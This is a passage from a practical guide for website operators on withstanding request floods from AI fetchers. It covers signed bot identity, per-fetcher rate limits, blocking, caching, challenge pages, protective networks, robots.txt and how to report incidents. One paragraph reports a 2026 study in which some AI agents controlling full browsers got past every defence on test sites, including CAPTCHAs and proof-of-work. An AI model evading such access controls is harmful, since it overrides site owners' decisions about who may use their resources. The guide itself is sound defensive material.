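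### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth, a proposal under development at the IETF, lets a website verify a bot by a digital signature instead of its IP address. The bot's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. For each request, the bot uses the secret key to sign details such as the website's name and an expiry time, and the website checks the signature with the public key. An impostor that copies the bot's label still can't produce a valid signature without the secret key.

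Cloudflare already recognises signed agents, according to *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), but the main specification is still a draft. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) calls verifiable identity the next problem for the web that agents use and argues that unverified labels are a liability for everyone except the companies that send them.

Signatures would stop impostors but not a reflected flood, because the AI company's own fetcher sends the flood's requests and would sign every one. *Proof-of-Agentness* notes that a verified identity doesn't establish whether a language model is taking part, because an ordinary script can use the same identity. A verified identity also doesn't reveal which user caused the fetch. Signatures would still let the website apply one limit to a fetcher whose addresses keep changing, and the AI company could hardly blame an impostor for requests it had signed.

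### Limiting or blocking a fetcher

Many web servers can limit the number of requests from each address. In the ChatGPT case, about 20 addresses were active at a time, so a limit of ten requests a second per address would have let through up to 200 a second, while the example site from earlier can build only 100 pages a second. A better limit applies to the total requests from one verified fetcher across all its addresses.

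Suppose the example site allows ChatGPT-User five pages a second in total and answers any further requests with a 300-byte refusal. The fetcher can then use only a twentieth of the site's capacity. Refusing nearly all of a 5,000-request burst takes about 1.5 megabytes of outgoing traffic, while serving the full pages would take 250 megabytes. The server should verify each address before counting the request, because if it counts by label alone, an impostor can use up the allowance and shut out the real fetcher.

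"Too many requests" and "forbidden" are good replies for refusing a request, because OpenAI's fetcher did not retry after either one when Chen and colleagues tested it, but did retry when the server reported that it was unavailable. "Forbidden" is also safer than "not found", because xAI's service promptly detected when a forbidden page became available, but kept treating a "not found" page as missing even after it became available. Fetchers may behave differently during a flood.

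Refusing requests did not stop more from arriving in the 2025 case, and refused requests still use part of the site's connection. If the traffic fills that connection, the hosting company or a protective network has to filter it before it reaches the site's connection.

An operator can also block all requests from the fetcher's addresses. Blocking only the addresses listed for ChatGPT-User should still let OpenAI's search crawler read the site. Blocking all of Azure would also cut off many unrelated businesses. A block limited to the listed addresses may miss some requests, because Flesch saw OpenAI's fetcher move to new address ranges several times.

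The main drawback of blocking is that AI services can no longer read the site for their users. This can continue after the block ends, because some services cache a failed fetch for hours. Chen and colleagues found that 70% of answers from OpenAI's service still quoted the old error even after the service had fetched the repaired page again. A ten-minute block could keep a page out of some answers for the rest of the day if a user asked about it during the block.

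For a newspaper or shop, that means losing readers or customers. Simon Wistow of Fastly told SecurityBrief Australia that websites want AI bots to index them because people find content that way. Blocks can also affect people who are not using AI. The hosting company Mythic Beasts admits in *Abusive AI Web Crawlers* that its measures against disguised crawlers shut out some legitimate users. A block should therefore expire automatically, perhaps after an hour, unless the flood continues.

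### Making each request cheaper

The operator can reduce the damage without turning visitors away by serving saved copies of pages. They can store finished versions of the most popular pages and make the error page a static file, so that requests for nonexistent addresses don't reach the database. The cache can also ignore URL parameters that the site doesn't use, so that many requests that vary the address to get around the cache still receive a saved copy. Facebook couldn't safely do this for pictures on other people's websites because it didn't know which parameters mattered there, but operators know which ones matter on their own sites.

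Caching takes time to set up, and visitors may see slightly outdated pages. It doesn't work for pages that differ for each visitor, such as shopping baskets, or for database searches with endless possible results. Those pages need a strict limit on requests or a login.

Another option is a challenge page, which makes the visitor's browser run a script that does a small calculation before the site opens. Anubis, a free program, works this way. Chen and colleagues tested whether three fetchers ran the scripts in a page, and none did, so they presumably could not get past the challenge. A challenge page protects pages that take a lot of resources to serve, but it removes them from AI answers as effectively as a block does, and it shuts out people who have turned scripts off.

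Challenges work less well against agents that control a full browser. Between January and May 2026, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues had six AI agents visit test sites with defences such as CAPTCHAs, proof-of-work and Cloudflare's free tools (*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, 2026). Some agents got past every defence. The researchers could still distinguish all six from people by combining technical details of their connections and browsers, but most small sites cannot do this.

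A protective network combines several of these measures and has far more capacity than a single server. Cloudflare, which offers a free plan, served 22.7% of websites in May 2026, according to figures that Fayolle and colleagues cite. The origin server should accept web traffic only from the network, or requests sent directly to its address will bypass the protection. The operator should also set a limit for verified bots, since a network that always admits them might let a reflected flood through.

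In return, the operator gives another company access to the site's traffic and some control over who can read it. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* notes that agents' access to websites depends on how intermediaries like this one enforce rules. An operator who wants the site to appear in AI answers should check which bots the network blocks by default.

### Why robots.txt and Retry-After don't stop a flood

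Web servers don't enforce robots.txt, so a bot can ignore the file and still receive a forbidden page. The standard covers crawlers and doesn't mention fetches that a user triggers, so AI companies decide for themselves whether their fetchers obey it.

Even a bot that obeys robots.txt may not read a new rule in time to stop a flood. GPTBot requested the file from Silvers's site five times, an average of once a month. Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's fetcher had checked the file within the previous hour for 99.9% of its page requests, but a flood can overwhelm a small site within seconds.

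The Retry-After header has a similar weakness. Web standards allow the visitor to ignore it, and it arrives only with the server's reply. If 5,000 fetches start at the same moment, they have all been sent before the first reply arrives, so the header could at most delay later attempts.

Both are still worth using because they take almost no effort. For example, robots.txt can keep cooperative crawlers away from slow search pages, which leaves more capacity for other visitors. But Fayolle and colleagues point out that some artists, hobbyists and beginners don't know about the file or have hosting companies that don't let them edit it.

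### Reporting the flood

The operator should first contact their own hosting company, which may be able to filter the traffic before it reaches the site. They should then contact the AI provider, which can stop the fetching and identify the client that caused it. The cloud company that hosts the fetcher can pass on a complaint or restrict its customer's machines, but it probably can't tell which of the AI provider's users was responsible.

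A useful report includes exact times with the time zone, the number of requests, the result of the address check and the full URLs of the requested pages, which the provider can search for in its own logs. The operator should list all the fetcher's IP addresses in one report and explain that they belong to one incident, because Microsoft's forms split Flesch's report into a separate case for each address. The operator should also ask the provider to keep its records, which it might otherwise soon delete.

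Reporting takes little effort, but the operator can't rely on a quick answer. Flesch got no useful reply from OpenAI or Microsoft in about a week, so the operator should apply limits before reporting.

### A small site without a protective network

Fastly (2025) warns that surges from fetchers put particular pressure on unprotected origin servers. The owner of such a site should prepare the static error page, the saved copies and the limit for each fetcher in advance, since they may not be able to log in to an overloaded server. An owner who pays for traffic should also set a billing alert. Customers on cheap shared hosting often can't change the server's settings, so they should ask the hosting company what it can filter and how to reach it at night.

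If the site goes down, the limits should be in place before it comes back, because Silvers saw some bots return immediately after an outage. He also suspects that many bots treat each subdomain as a separate website, so the limits should cover all subdomains together.

The club's forum from the earlier example can build five pages a second. If it limits each AI fetcher to one page a second and refuses any further requests, its members keep about four-fifths of its capacity during a flood from one fetcher, as long as the refusals don't use up its bandwidth.
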